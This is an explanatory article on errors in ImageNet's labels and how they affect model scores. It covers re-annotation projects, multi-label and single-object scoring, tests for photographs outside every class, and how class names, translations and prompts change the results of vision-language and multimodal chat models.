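In the last row of the table, Noisy Student predicted the new labels slightly better than ImageNet's own labels did. The comparison did not favour Noisy Student, which had no part in suggesting candidate labels. The original label was always a candidate and, for animals, carried an extra vote.

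Shankar and colleagues used multi-label scoring to compare models with people. Five people trained on the 1,000 classes labelled photographs, and the best of them did about as well as the best models of 2020. People still did better than the models on classes of objects, as opposed to animals. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, a panel of five reviewed the people's answers as well as the models' on 1,000 photographs, so a person could get credit for an object that no model had named. The 2014 test had accepted only the original label.

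The model ViT-3B had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, but scored 96.3% on Shankar and colleagues' labels. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed its 676 apparent mistakes. After the review, 378 mistakes remained and the score was 97.9%. The error rate had fallen from more than 10% to about 2%, mostly because the labels and the scoring changed.

They graded each remaining mistake by severity. A mistake was major if someone who understood the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". It was minor if it was subtler, such as labeling a kuvasz "Great Pyrenees", another large white dog. They judged 40.7% of the mistakes, about 154 photographs, to be major. For a second model, Greedy Soups, the share was 35.7%.

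In nearly two-thirds of its mistakes, ViT-3B confused similar classes. Another 14.3% involved something that had no class of its own, such as a chinchilla that the model called a hamster in a photograph labelled "syringe". In 13.8% of cases the surroundings seem to have misled the model, as when it answered "desktop computer" for a desk that had a monitor and a mouse but no computer. The other 7.9% involved unusual examples of their class.

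The five researchers who made these judgments acknowledge that their own view of the world influenced the grades. Their result does not show that ImageNet was finished, or that models were still wrong one time in ten. Vasudevan and colleagues also built a small test, ImageNet-M, from 68 images on which several strong models had made major mistakes. They think a good model should label nearly all of them correctly. Each image counts for about 1.5 percentage points, so a small difference between two models means little.

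TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, now distributes Shankar and colleagues' labels with these corrections. Anyone comparing scores on those labels has to check which version each paper used.

### How a model learns ImageNet's habits

When several labels are valid for an image, a model can choose the original one only if something in the picture indicates which it is. Annotators considered "military uniform" the main label for many photographs in the class "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet), but models trained on ImageNet still answer "pickelhaube".

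Tsipras and colleagues think that these models have learned a one-sided pattern from the training photographs. Pictures labeled "pickelhaube" often include a military uniform, but pictures labeled "military uniform" rarely include a pickelhaube. We would expect this from how the photographs were found, since a search for such a rare word mostly returns pictures that someone took or captioned because of the helmet. A model therefore does better if it answers "pickelhaube" whenever it detects a spike, even when the uniform fills most of the picture.

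Favoring the helmet makes some sense, because a person describing the photograph might well mention it first as the unusual part. But this habit raises a model's top-1 accuracy without making the model better at recognizing objects, and a model that ignores the uniform may do badly in a setting where the uniform matters. Multi-label accuracy counts either label as correct, so favoring the helmet doesn't raise the score.

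Models favor the original label well beyond helmets. Tsipras and colleagues looked at the 650 photographs for which workers' choice of main object didn't match the original label. Models gave the original label for these much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Beyer and colleagues also compared models with random choice, and found the same preference for "desktop computer" and an even more extreme one for "muzzle". For "muzzle", a model that picked at random among the valid labels would match the original 73.8% of the time, while Noisy Student matched it every time.

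Training for longer seems to strengthen such habits. When Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the training set instead of 90, its accuracy on the original labels hardly changed, from 76.0% to 75.9%, but its accuracy on the new labels fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. The larger ResNet-152 lost 0.9 points on the original labels and 1.8 on the new ones.

In ordinary training, the model has to divide a total probability of 1 among the 1,000 classes, so if a photograph of a desk and a monitor has the label "desk", training pushes the probability of "monitor" down. Beyer and colleagues trained the network to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and removed the tenth of the training photographs whose labels disagreed with another model's predictions. With both changes, the network's accuracy after 900 passes through the training photographs was 78.5% on the original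 labels and 84.1% on the new ones. The photographs were mostly the same, so the way the network used the labels had been part of what limited its accuracy.

### Recent models on the 2026 labels

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, published in August 2026, gives the most complete figures. It scored ten models on the 48,114 photographs with at least one valid label, and the table shows six of the models. The first three are multimodal large language models, SigLIP 2 is a vision-language model, and the last two learned directly from ImageNet's labels. The final column covers the 2,763 photographs whose original label the annotators replaced with a single different one.

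| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change in points | New labels, where they replace the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 46.11% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 45.71% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 | 45.93% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 42.60% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 36.74% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 35.58% |

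Models that learned less from ImageNet's labels gain more when those labels are corrected. EVA-02 is the best of the six models overall but the worst on images where the annotators overruled ImageNet, presumably because it had learned to reproduce many of the labels they rejected. It gained points from the correction for naming other objects in the images, but lost about as many for repeating ImageNet's errors.

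The photographs without a valid label support the same conclusion. On all 50,000 photographs, EVA-02 matches 90.73% of the original labels and GPT-5.4 matches 71.32%. Comparing these figures with those for the 48,114 photographs with a valid label shows that EVA-02 gave the original label for about 75% of the other 1,886 and GPT-5.4 for about 40%, although the annotators had found no object of that class. Some agreement is natural, since "hamster" may be the nearest class to a chinchilla. But GPT-5.4 differed from the original labels much more often on these photographs than on the rest.

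The pattern may also arise because the models' suggestions nudged the annotators towards answers that OpenCLIP and multimodal models tend to give, which would favour related models. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the annotators could ignore the suggestions, but the August figures can't rule out that it explains part of it.

The new labels also change the models' ranking. EfficientNetV2 drops from third of the ten, ahead of every vision-language model, to fifth, behind two versions of SigLIP 2. EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7. Part of the remaining gap has to do with language rather than vision, because GPT-5.4 described each photograph in its own words and a second program matched the description to a class name.

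Kisel and colleagues had found much the same on the 625 classes finished by March 2026. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02's fell from 90.1% to 90.0%. PaliGemma 2, the weakest model in that test, gained 10.8 points. Their rule for photographs without a valid label made the new scores slightly higher than the August rule would have.

The ranking also depends on whose corrections a researcher uses. The August paper scored the same models on three earlier sets of labels:

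| Corrected labels | Photographs scored | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 | EVA-02 on the same sample with ReImageNet's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 73.9% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 46,837 | 77.5% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 78.2% | 96.3% | 91.2% |

EVA-02's score varies by more than 11 points between sets of labels, and the last column shows that the choice of photographs isn't the reason. If Tsipras and colleagues' workers picked the wrong breed of terrier, a model that named the right breed was marked wrong. On the 1,327 photographs where those workers settled on a single label other than the original, EVA-02 scores 16.4% by their labels and 76.7% by ReImageNet's. Shankar and colleagues rejected far fewer of the original labels, which favors a model trained on those labels.

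*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, published by a related team in September 2026 (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues), reports scores on ReImageNet's labels for 16 models, some of them new to these comparisons. EVA-02 is still first with 91.5%, and the best vision-language model scores 88.6%. DINOv3, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, scores 90.1%, compared with 87.7% in August. The August test classified each photograph by finding the most similar training photographs, while the September test trained a small classifier on top of the network. This change in method made twice as much difference to DINOv3's score as the corrected labels had.

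### Is the new scoring too easy?

Multi-label accuracy is lenient because it accepts any of several labels as correct. On the 16,666 photographs with several labels, EVA-02 scores 91.1%, but it would score 58.8% if only the label of the largest object counted. Scores on the new labels therefore aren't directly comparable with the top-1 scores charted since 2012.

Having more correct labels for a photograph may help a model only slightly, and accuracy can even fall. EVA-02 is right on 91.5% of photographs with one label and 92.3% of those with six or more, while DINOv3 drops from 89.0% to 84.4%. Photographs with many labels tend to be busy scenes full of small objects, so each object is harder to recognise.

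*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* accepts the objection and offers stricter tests alongside the lenient one. The simplest uses only the 31,448 photographs with a single label. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on these and GPT-5.4 scores 77.9%, but the test leaves out a third of the validation set, including most pictures of desks.

The more ambitious test uses crops that show one object at a time, based on the boxes the team had drawn around each object. Crops that fitted tightly around the object removed too much of the scene, and EVA-02's accuracy on them was only 58.0%. The team therefore enlarged each crop in all four directions until it was about to touch another box, leaving out any object whose box already overlapped another. The resulting 38,628 crops each contain exactly one annotated object and cover 82% of the original picture on average.

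| Model | Whole photographs, any valid label | Enlarged crops, one object |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 89.0% | 78.9% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 76.7% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 65.8% |

All the models do much worse on the crops, and EVA-02 loses its lead. Models trained on ImageNet learned from whole photographs, in which the setting helps to identify the object and perhaps also hints at the label. (The team didn't run GPT-5.4 on the crops because of the computing cost.)

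The crops restore the old rule of one label per picture, but the pictures are different. A top-1 score published in 2016 therefore still can't be compared directly with a score on the crops, although anyone who has the model can run it again. The crops also leave out some of the hardest cases. A car wheel's box normally lies inside the car's, so the test drops both objects. This makes the scoring cleaner, but the test measures little about how models handle parts and wholes.

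It usually makes sense to report both multi-label accuracy on whole photographs, which measures how often a model's answer is acceptable, and the score on a single-object test, which measures whether it can recognise a particular thing. Top-1 accuracy on the original labels remains useful for comparisons with old papers, but a one-point difference between two strong models may reflect only how well each has learned the quirks of ImageNet's labels.

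### Benchmarks built on ImageNet-1k

Researchers have built many other tests from ImageNet-1k. Some reuse its photographs and keep every wrong label. ImageNet-C, for example, adds blur, noise and other damage to the validation set. Others collect new pictures for the same classes, so they inherit the overlaps and misleading names in the class list. However carefully their makers choose the pictures, "sunglass" and "sunglasses" still overlap if they remain separate classes.

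*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* estimates the errors in six tests of the second type without relabelling them. It uses only photographs on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, two models whose mistakes are fairly independent, give the same answer. The corrected labels for ImageNet-1k differ from that shared answer 4.74% of the time. The labels for ImageNetV2, the 2019 attempt to reproduce the validation set, differ from it 11.15% of the time. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the extra 6.41 percentage points must come from faulty labels, which means that at least 436 of the 6,801 ImageNetV2 photographs on which the models agree have a faulty label.

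For the other tests, the team recalculated the ImageNet-1k rate using only the classes that each test contains:

| Test | What it contains | Rate on ImageNet-1k | Rate on the test | Ratio | Estimated minimum of faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected as before | 4.74% | 11.15% | 2.4 | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a standard model got wrong | 2.57% | 14.80% | 5.8 | 433 |
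| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other depictions | 2.97% | 4.99% | 1.7 | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2.8 | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in odd positions | 5.30% | 8.96% | 1.7 | 436 |
| CounterAnimal | Animals against unusual backgrounds | 1.95% | 4.76% | 2.4 | 293 |

The ratios range from 1.7 to 5.8, but they probably overstate the problem. ReImageNet accepts several labels for a photograph, whereas these tests generally accept only one. If both models predict "monitor" for a new photograph labelled "desk", the method counts an error, although the label is incomplete rather than wrong.

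It is also doubtful that the models are equally reliable on some of the tests. ImageNet-A consists of pictures chosen because a model misclassified them, so other models are more likely to make the same mistakes on them. Both GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 are also less accurate on drawings and toys than on ordinary photographs. The estimate for ImageNetV2 is the most believable, because its makers followed the original procedure closely. Someone would have to look at the disputed photographs to turn any of these estimates into a count.

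### Photographs that belong to no class

Photographs without a valid label can't be used to measure accuracy, but they can test whether a model can detect that none of its 1,000 labels fits. Rozumnyi and colleagues built such a test, starting with 2,597 validation photographs that they say ReImageNet's annotators had not assigned to any class. The August paper on ReImageNet reports only 1,886 such photographs.

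The difference appears to come mainly from how uncertain photographs were counted. ReImageNet's annotators marked 474 of the 2,597 photographs as showing none of the classes and 2,123 as uncertain. The August paper describes its 1,886 photographs as containing no ImageNet-1k object, but that is far more than 474, so it probably includes many of the uncertain ones. Other uncertain photographs may have counted as labelled in August because an annotator had still listed a possible class.

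The annotators were also still revising their work. A May 2026 version of the dataset's page, *ReImageNet*, put the share of photographs without a valid label at 4.7%, which would be about 2,350. The three counts thus come from different stages of the work, and none of the sources explains how to get from one to another.

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked all 2,597 photographs again. Two annotators judged each one separately, using a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and a list of similar classes. A third joined them when they disagreed.

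| ReImageNet's mark | Photographs | No valid class, and identified as something else | A valid class after all | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the classes | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Even where ReImageNet's annotators had been confident that no class applied, the new check found a valid class in 42% of the photographs. If the check is right, between 1.3% and 3.3% of the validation set has no valid class, depending on how the unclear cases are counted, compared with 3.8% in the August paper.

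The 655 identified photographs became Fi-ImageNet-1k. They show 522 different things. One is a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". More than half of the photographs show a close relative of the originally labelled class, such as another species or breed.

Rozumnyi and colleagues scored each model by setting a threshold at which it accepts 95% of ordinary validation photographs as belonging to one of ImageNet's classes, then counting how many it also accepts of the 655 photographs that belong to none. EVA-02 accepted 65.0% of them, even with the best of 21 methods for detecting outsiders. It accepted 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier test whose makers had also removed pictures of ImageNet's classes. The 655 photographs are harder because ImageNet's workers had already judged that each one belonged to a class.

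SigLIP 2 did a little worse than EVA-02 and accepted 71.8%. But when the researchers added the correct names of the 522 things to the list of possible answers, it accepted only 6.0% and could distinguish the barb from the ray.

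## Naming the classes for models that read text

A classifier trained on ImageNet learns class numbers. If someone renamed class 134 from "crane" to "teapot", the model would still put the same birds in it, and its accuracy would not change. A vision-language model such as SigLIP 2 is not trained on these numbers and identifies each class only by its name, so a misleading name can make it misclassify every photograph in the class.

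### From a name to a prediction

OpenAI's CLIP set the pattern for these models. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP has two neural networks, one for text and one for images, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length. Training adjusts the networks so that an image's list is similar to the list for its own text and different from the lists for other images' texts.

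Classifying an ImageNet photograph then takes four steps:

1. Put each of the 1,000 class names into a sentence, such as "A photo of a whippet."
2. Run each sentence through the text network, which gives a list *t*(*c*) for each class *c*.
3. Run the photograph through the image network, which gives a list *v*.
4. Choose the class whose list points in the direction closest to the photograph's, meaning the one with the highest value of

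cos(*v*, *t*(*c*)) = *v* · *t*(*c*) / (|*v*| |*t*(*c*)|)

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

CLIP is given each class name in a sentence because text found next to a picture is rarely a single word. Using "A photo of a" instead of the bare name raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the lists of numbers CLIP computes from 80 different sentences added another 3.5, and the best version of CLIP reached 76.2%. *zero shot metadata*, a copy of some of these sentences on Hugging Face, includes "a bad photo of the", "art of the" and "itap of a", where "itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture". These sentences describe how someone depicted the thing, but they can't add what sort of thing it is, because the same sentence has to work for a whippet and a teapot.

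Models that learned from text can also use writing inside a photograph. The annotators for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* marked 284 single-label photographs that people can classify only by reading text in them. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 96.1% on these, compared with 89.7% on all single-label photographs. EfficientNetV2, which learned from class numbers, scored lower on the 284 photographs (82.0%) than on the full single-label set (88.8%).

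### What the words leave out

CLIP receives a synset's words but not its identifier, definition or links to other synsets. Radford and colleagues pointed out that a text network given only a class name can't tell which sense of the word is meant, and that ImageNet includes both the bird and the machine called a crane. If both classes are named "crane", the network produces the same embedding for each, so the two classes tie on every photograph. A program that breaks ties by choosing the class listed first would label every crane a bird and get at most 50 of the 100 validation photographs of cranes right.

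Another example is "boxer", a label in a collection of pet photographs, which could mean a dog or an athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to every sentence makes the meaning clear in that collection, but no similar phrase fits all of ImageNet-1k.

Other pairs are nearly as confusing. "Cardigan" is a garment and also the first name listed for the Cardigan Welsh corgi class. WordNet capitalizes the dog's name, but CLIP converts all text to lower case. "Maillot" appears in the names of two classes. Kisel and colleagues looked them up in WordNet and found that one means "tights for dancers or gymnasts" and the other "a woman's one-piece bathing suit".

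A class name can mislead even if no other class shares it. ImageNet's "sorrel" is a horse of a certain colour, but most people who write the word mean a plant. The text network therefore produces a list of numbers that suits the plant, even though the plant isn't among the 1,000 classes, and photographs of horses end up closer to the list for another class.

### Rewriting the names

Kisel and colleagues found that CLIP's published code contains a rewritten list of ImageNet class names, with a comment that the names need more work. Another copy of the list on Hugging Face, *clipL336_TTR / imagenet_classes.py*, renames one dog class "Cardigan Welsh Corgi" and one bird class "kite (bird of prey)".

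Some changes are less helpful. ImageNet's "eft", a young newt that lives on land, became "newt", which also covers the class before it, "smooth newt". The name "red wolf or maned wolf" keeps WordNet's mistake of treating the two as synonyms. The maned wolf is a different species, found in South America.

To measure the effect of names, Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP with ImageNet's names and then with OpenAI's. They also tried replacing some of OpenAI's names with their own. The table shows the classes they listed as gaining most from OpenAI's names, followed by four that they renamed themselves:

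| Name before | Accuracy | Name after | Accuracy | Renamed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% | OpenAI |
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% | OpenAI |
| redbone | 0% | Redbone Coonhound | 78% | OpenAI |
| rock beauty, Holocanthus tricolor | 22% | rock beauty fish | 96% | OpenAI |
| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% | OpenAI |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% | Kisel and colleagues |
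| vespa | 42% | motor scooter | 82% | Kisel and colleagues |
| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% | Kisel and colleagues |
| sailboat | 76% | yawl (boat) | 100% | Kisel and colleagues |

The photographs and the model stayed the same, so a score of 0% for "sorrel" does not measure OpenCLIP's ability to recognise a horse. The effect on overall accuracy is much smaller, because each class has a thousandth of the validation photographs. OpenAI's five changes in the table add up to about 0.4 percentage points.

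Four of those five new names include the kind of animal, which is a horse, a hound or a fish. WordNet's kind-of links already record this, so a program could add it automatically. Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero Shot Generalization*, did so by adding words from above and below a class in the WordNet tree to its sentence, which corrected some typical errors. They found that 350 of the 1,000 classes have narrower synsets below them, so a program could also add examples to many class names.

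Everyday words weren't always an improvement. Three of the four later changes mostly undid OpenAI's rewriting by bringing back the ImageNet names "motor scooter", "coffeepot" and "yawl". "Sailboat" is more familiar than "yawl", but it also describes the schooners, catamarans and trimarans in other classes.

A class's accuracy depends on the names of similar classes as well as its own. When "coffeemaker" was renamed "coffeepot", accuracy on "espresso machine" rose from 50% to 72%, although its own name hadn't changed. Presumably, photographs of espresso machines had been misclassified as "coffeemaker". Renaming a class can also lower accuracy on a similar one. The gain for "notebook computer" may have come partly from a loss for "laptop", since the two classes show the same objects.

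### Correcting the test or tuning to it

The best argument for naming the class "kayak" is that all 50 of its validation photographs show kayaks. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn what the class contains from about 1,300 examples, but a vision-language model has only the name to go by. If the name is wrong, the answers counted as mistakes reflect the list of names more than the model's ability.

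But Kisel and colleagues found their names "by trial and error", using scores on validation photographs. A name chosen that way may describe the photographs accurately, or may just work well with OpenCLIP. For example, the 100% score for "yawl (boat)" doesn't establish that all 50 boats are yawls.

A reasonable test of a new name is whether someone could justify it by looking at the photographs, without running a model. "Kayak" passes easily. "Domestic ferret", the name Kisel and colleagues gave the class "black-footed ferret" in 2026, also passes because an expert had already found that most of the class's photographs show pets. A name chosen only because a model scores better with it than with its synonyms fails the test, and it needs to be checked on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

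Even a justified name makes comparisons uneven. A model trained on photographs that mostly show canoes is tested on a different kind of boat, while the vision-language model is given the correct name for that boat. Choosing names from the training photographs would avoid tuning to the test, but the class would probably still be called "canoe".

Renaming cannot fix some classes. Kisel and colleagues found that the photographs in the two "maillot" classes look the same, so they accept either answer, even though the glosses would support the separate names "tights" and "bathing suit". They also accept either answer for "missile" and "projectile, missile", because most of the photographs in the second class show missiles. Under that rule, "missile" becomes a correct answer for the "projectile" photograph that Tsipras and colleagues printed in 2020.

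At the extreme, a program can fit class names to pictures without a person choosing the names. In *Learning To Name Classes for Vision and Language Models*, Parisot and colleagues (2023) replaced each class name with a list of numbers that a program adjusts to fit labelled photographs of the class. They could then look up the ordinary word closest to each list. In a collection of street scenes, the learned name for "tricycle" was closest to "rickshaw", which described the vehicles in the pictures better. The learned name for "traffic light" was far from the word's meaning because the pictures differed so much from ordinary images of traffic lights.

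Learned names can help find labels that need attention, as "tricycle" did, but using them to score models amounts to training on the collection. Kisel and colleagues rejected them in 2026 because a model using them would no longer be classifying zero-shot. They instead used the handmade names from their 2024 study, although these had also come partly from trial and error on validation photographs.

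### Class names in other languages

The sense of a class name matters again in translation. ImageNet's "walking stick" is an insect, but a translator who sees only the words would probably choose the word for a cane. In *Babel-ImageNet*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2023) avoided this by looking up each class's WordNet identifier in BabelNet, a multilingual network of word senses that links to WordNet, and collecting the words listed there for that sense in 100 languages.

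They then removed machine translations and words identical to an English name for the class. Removing the identical words keeps a model from getting credit in another language, such as Finnish, for a word it knows from English. They used the first remaining word in BabelNet's order as the class name, and dropped a class for any language in which it had no words left. A check of seven languages found errors in 5.4% of the names on average.

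The table shows the accuracy of three multilingual models. The columns group languages by how many of the 1,000 classes have a name:

| Model | English | 668 to 1,000 classes | 334 to 667 | 101 to 333 | 100 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mSigLIP | 75.1% | 56.7% | 48.2% | 29.1% | 17.3% |
| OpenCLIP (largest multilingual version) | 77.0% | 52.2% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| NLLB-SigLIP (large version) | 52.0% | 39.8% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 40.6% |

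Choosing among 100 classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, so scores should rise from left to right if a model handled all the languages equally well. The first two models' scores fall steeply. NLLB-SigLIP, which was trained on captions translated into about 200 languages, scores lower than those two in English but far higher in languages with few class names.

Some of the loss may come from the names. BabelNet's first word isn't necessarily the one people use, and nobody tested alternatives, as OpenAI and Kisel and colleagues did in English. But most of the loss probably comes from the models, because Geigle and colleagues found that accuracy on these names closely tracked how well a model matched pictures with captions in the same language.

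A WordNet identifier specifies one sense, but the model receives only the word chosen for it, which may have several senses. Translation sometimes removes the ambiguity. For example, the two senses of "crane" have different names in German, "Kranich" for the bird and "Kran" for the machine.

### Asking a chat model

A multimodal chat model, such as GPT-4o, answers in text, so a researcher has to decide how to ask and how to turn the answer into one of the 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues compared three methods in 2026:

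- **Free answer:** the model names the main object in its own words. A text network then turns the answer and all the class names into lists of numbers, and the nearest class name counts as the prediction.
- **Multiple choice:** the model picks from four names, one of which is the correct label.
- **Full list:** the prompt contains all 1,000 class names, and the model has to return one of them.

Models given the full list don't always stick to it. LLaVA-OneVision gave an answer that wasn't on the list for 26.8% of photographs, Qwen3-VL for 10.5%, GPT-4o for 5.3% and InternVL3.5 for 0.9%. Earlier studies had counted such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead matched them to the nearest class name, as with free answers. The table gives accuracy on the original labels for the same 31,250 photographs:

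| Model | Free answer | Full list, other answers wrong | Full list, other answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% |

The choice of method changes which model looks better. LLaVA-OneVision beats InternVL3.5 by almost 3 points on free answers but loses by more than 20 on the strict full list. Much of that loss comes from LLaVA-OneVision's failure to follow instructions.

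Matching assigned the right class to only about a third of GPT-4o's 1,647 answers that weren't on the list. Of the 1,647, roughly 35% were fragments of a listed name, and 3% were names from OpenAI's older list, which wasn't in the prompt but was presumably in the model's training data. GPT-4o also gave answers outside the list much more often, 16.4% of the time, when the annotators had found no valid class in the photograph. Such an answer is sensible in that case, but the matching rule still converts it to an ImageNet class.

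Multiple choice gives far higher scores. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 625 photographs, one from each class:

| Names offered along with the original label | Accuracy on the original labels |
|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6% |
| Three classes with similar names | 95.9% |
| Three classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 999 other classes | 74.7% |

LLaVA-OneVision scored 99.3% with three random alternatives, but 42.6% with the full list. Alternatives with similar names are a weaker test than alternatives with similar pictures, because classes with similar names don't always look alike. For "lens cap", the method based on names offered "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which few people would mistake for a lens cap.

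Multiple choice also shares a weakness with ImageNet's original confirmation question. The sample included 36 photographs that the annotators had relabeled. When the choices were the original label and three random classes, GPT-4o almost always chose the original. When Kisel and colleagues offered both the original and new labels, it chose the new one about half the time. A high multiple-choice score can therefore mean just that the label fit better than the other three choices, even if it was wrong.

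Batching and answer format also affect accuracy. Sending GPT-4o ten photographs of the same class together raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 86.0%, because it tended to give the whole batch one label. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy dropped from 42.6% to 7.7% when it was asked for class numbers instead of names, even though the prompt listed the name for each number.

### Why free answers return to everyday names

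Chat models learned from text by people who say "dog" more often than "whippet". Sawyer and colleagues found that the models tend to do the same when they aren't given a list of class names. The matching step then has to assign "dog" to whichever class name is nearest.

Kisel and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt to discourage general labels. They asked for the most specific label that fits, gave examples such as "golden retriever puppy", and told most of the models to avoid "dog", "car" and "bird" if the picture allowed something narrower. Their free-answer scores thus measure how well a model names things under instructions designed for ImageNet, and its answers to an ordinary user would be quite different.

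The prompt can also lead a model to give an answer more specific than the class. For a photograph that the annotators labelled "suspension bridge", Qwen3-VL answered "Brooklyn bridge". Even if that identification is right, it counts as correct only if the text network places "Brooklyn bridge" closer to "suspension bridge" than to any other class name.

With the same answers from Qwen3-VL, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% depending on which text network did the matching and whether the class names were in sentences. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether the model failed to recognise the object or the text network failed to match its answer to the right class. The August 2026 test of GPT-5.4 used the same prompt, so its scores have the same uncertainty. GPT-4o did about 5 points better when given the full list than when answering freely, and GPT-5.4 might too.

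A cruder method counts an answer as correct only if it contains the class name. *Fine-R1* (2026) reports average scores of 8% to 14% under this method for seven small general-purpose chat models on aircraft, birds, cars, dogs, flowers and pets. "Dog" and "teapot" both score zero for a photograph of a whippet, and so do synonyms of the class name. Kisel and colleagues found that two of the four models they tested both ways did better with free answers than with a list, whereas earlier work using the cruder method had concluded that chat models always do worse with free answers.

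*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) keeps the difference between a broad answer and a wrong one. A language model compares each answer with the label and judges whether it is wrong, generic, less specific or more specific, or whether the model declined to answer. Correctness is the share of answers that aren't wrong, and a separate measure of specificity runs from 0 to 1. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

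2 × specificity × correctness / (specificity + correctness)

Specificity is 0.5 if all the correct answers are generic. A model that gave only generic answers, 90% of them correct, would therefore score 0.64. "Dog" gets partial credit for a whippet, and "kayak" can count as a more specific answer for "canoe". The language model that judges the answers must still interpret each label, so it too can misinterpret a label like "sorrel".
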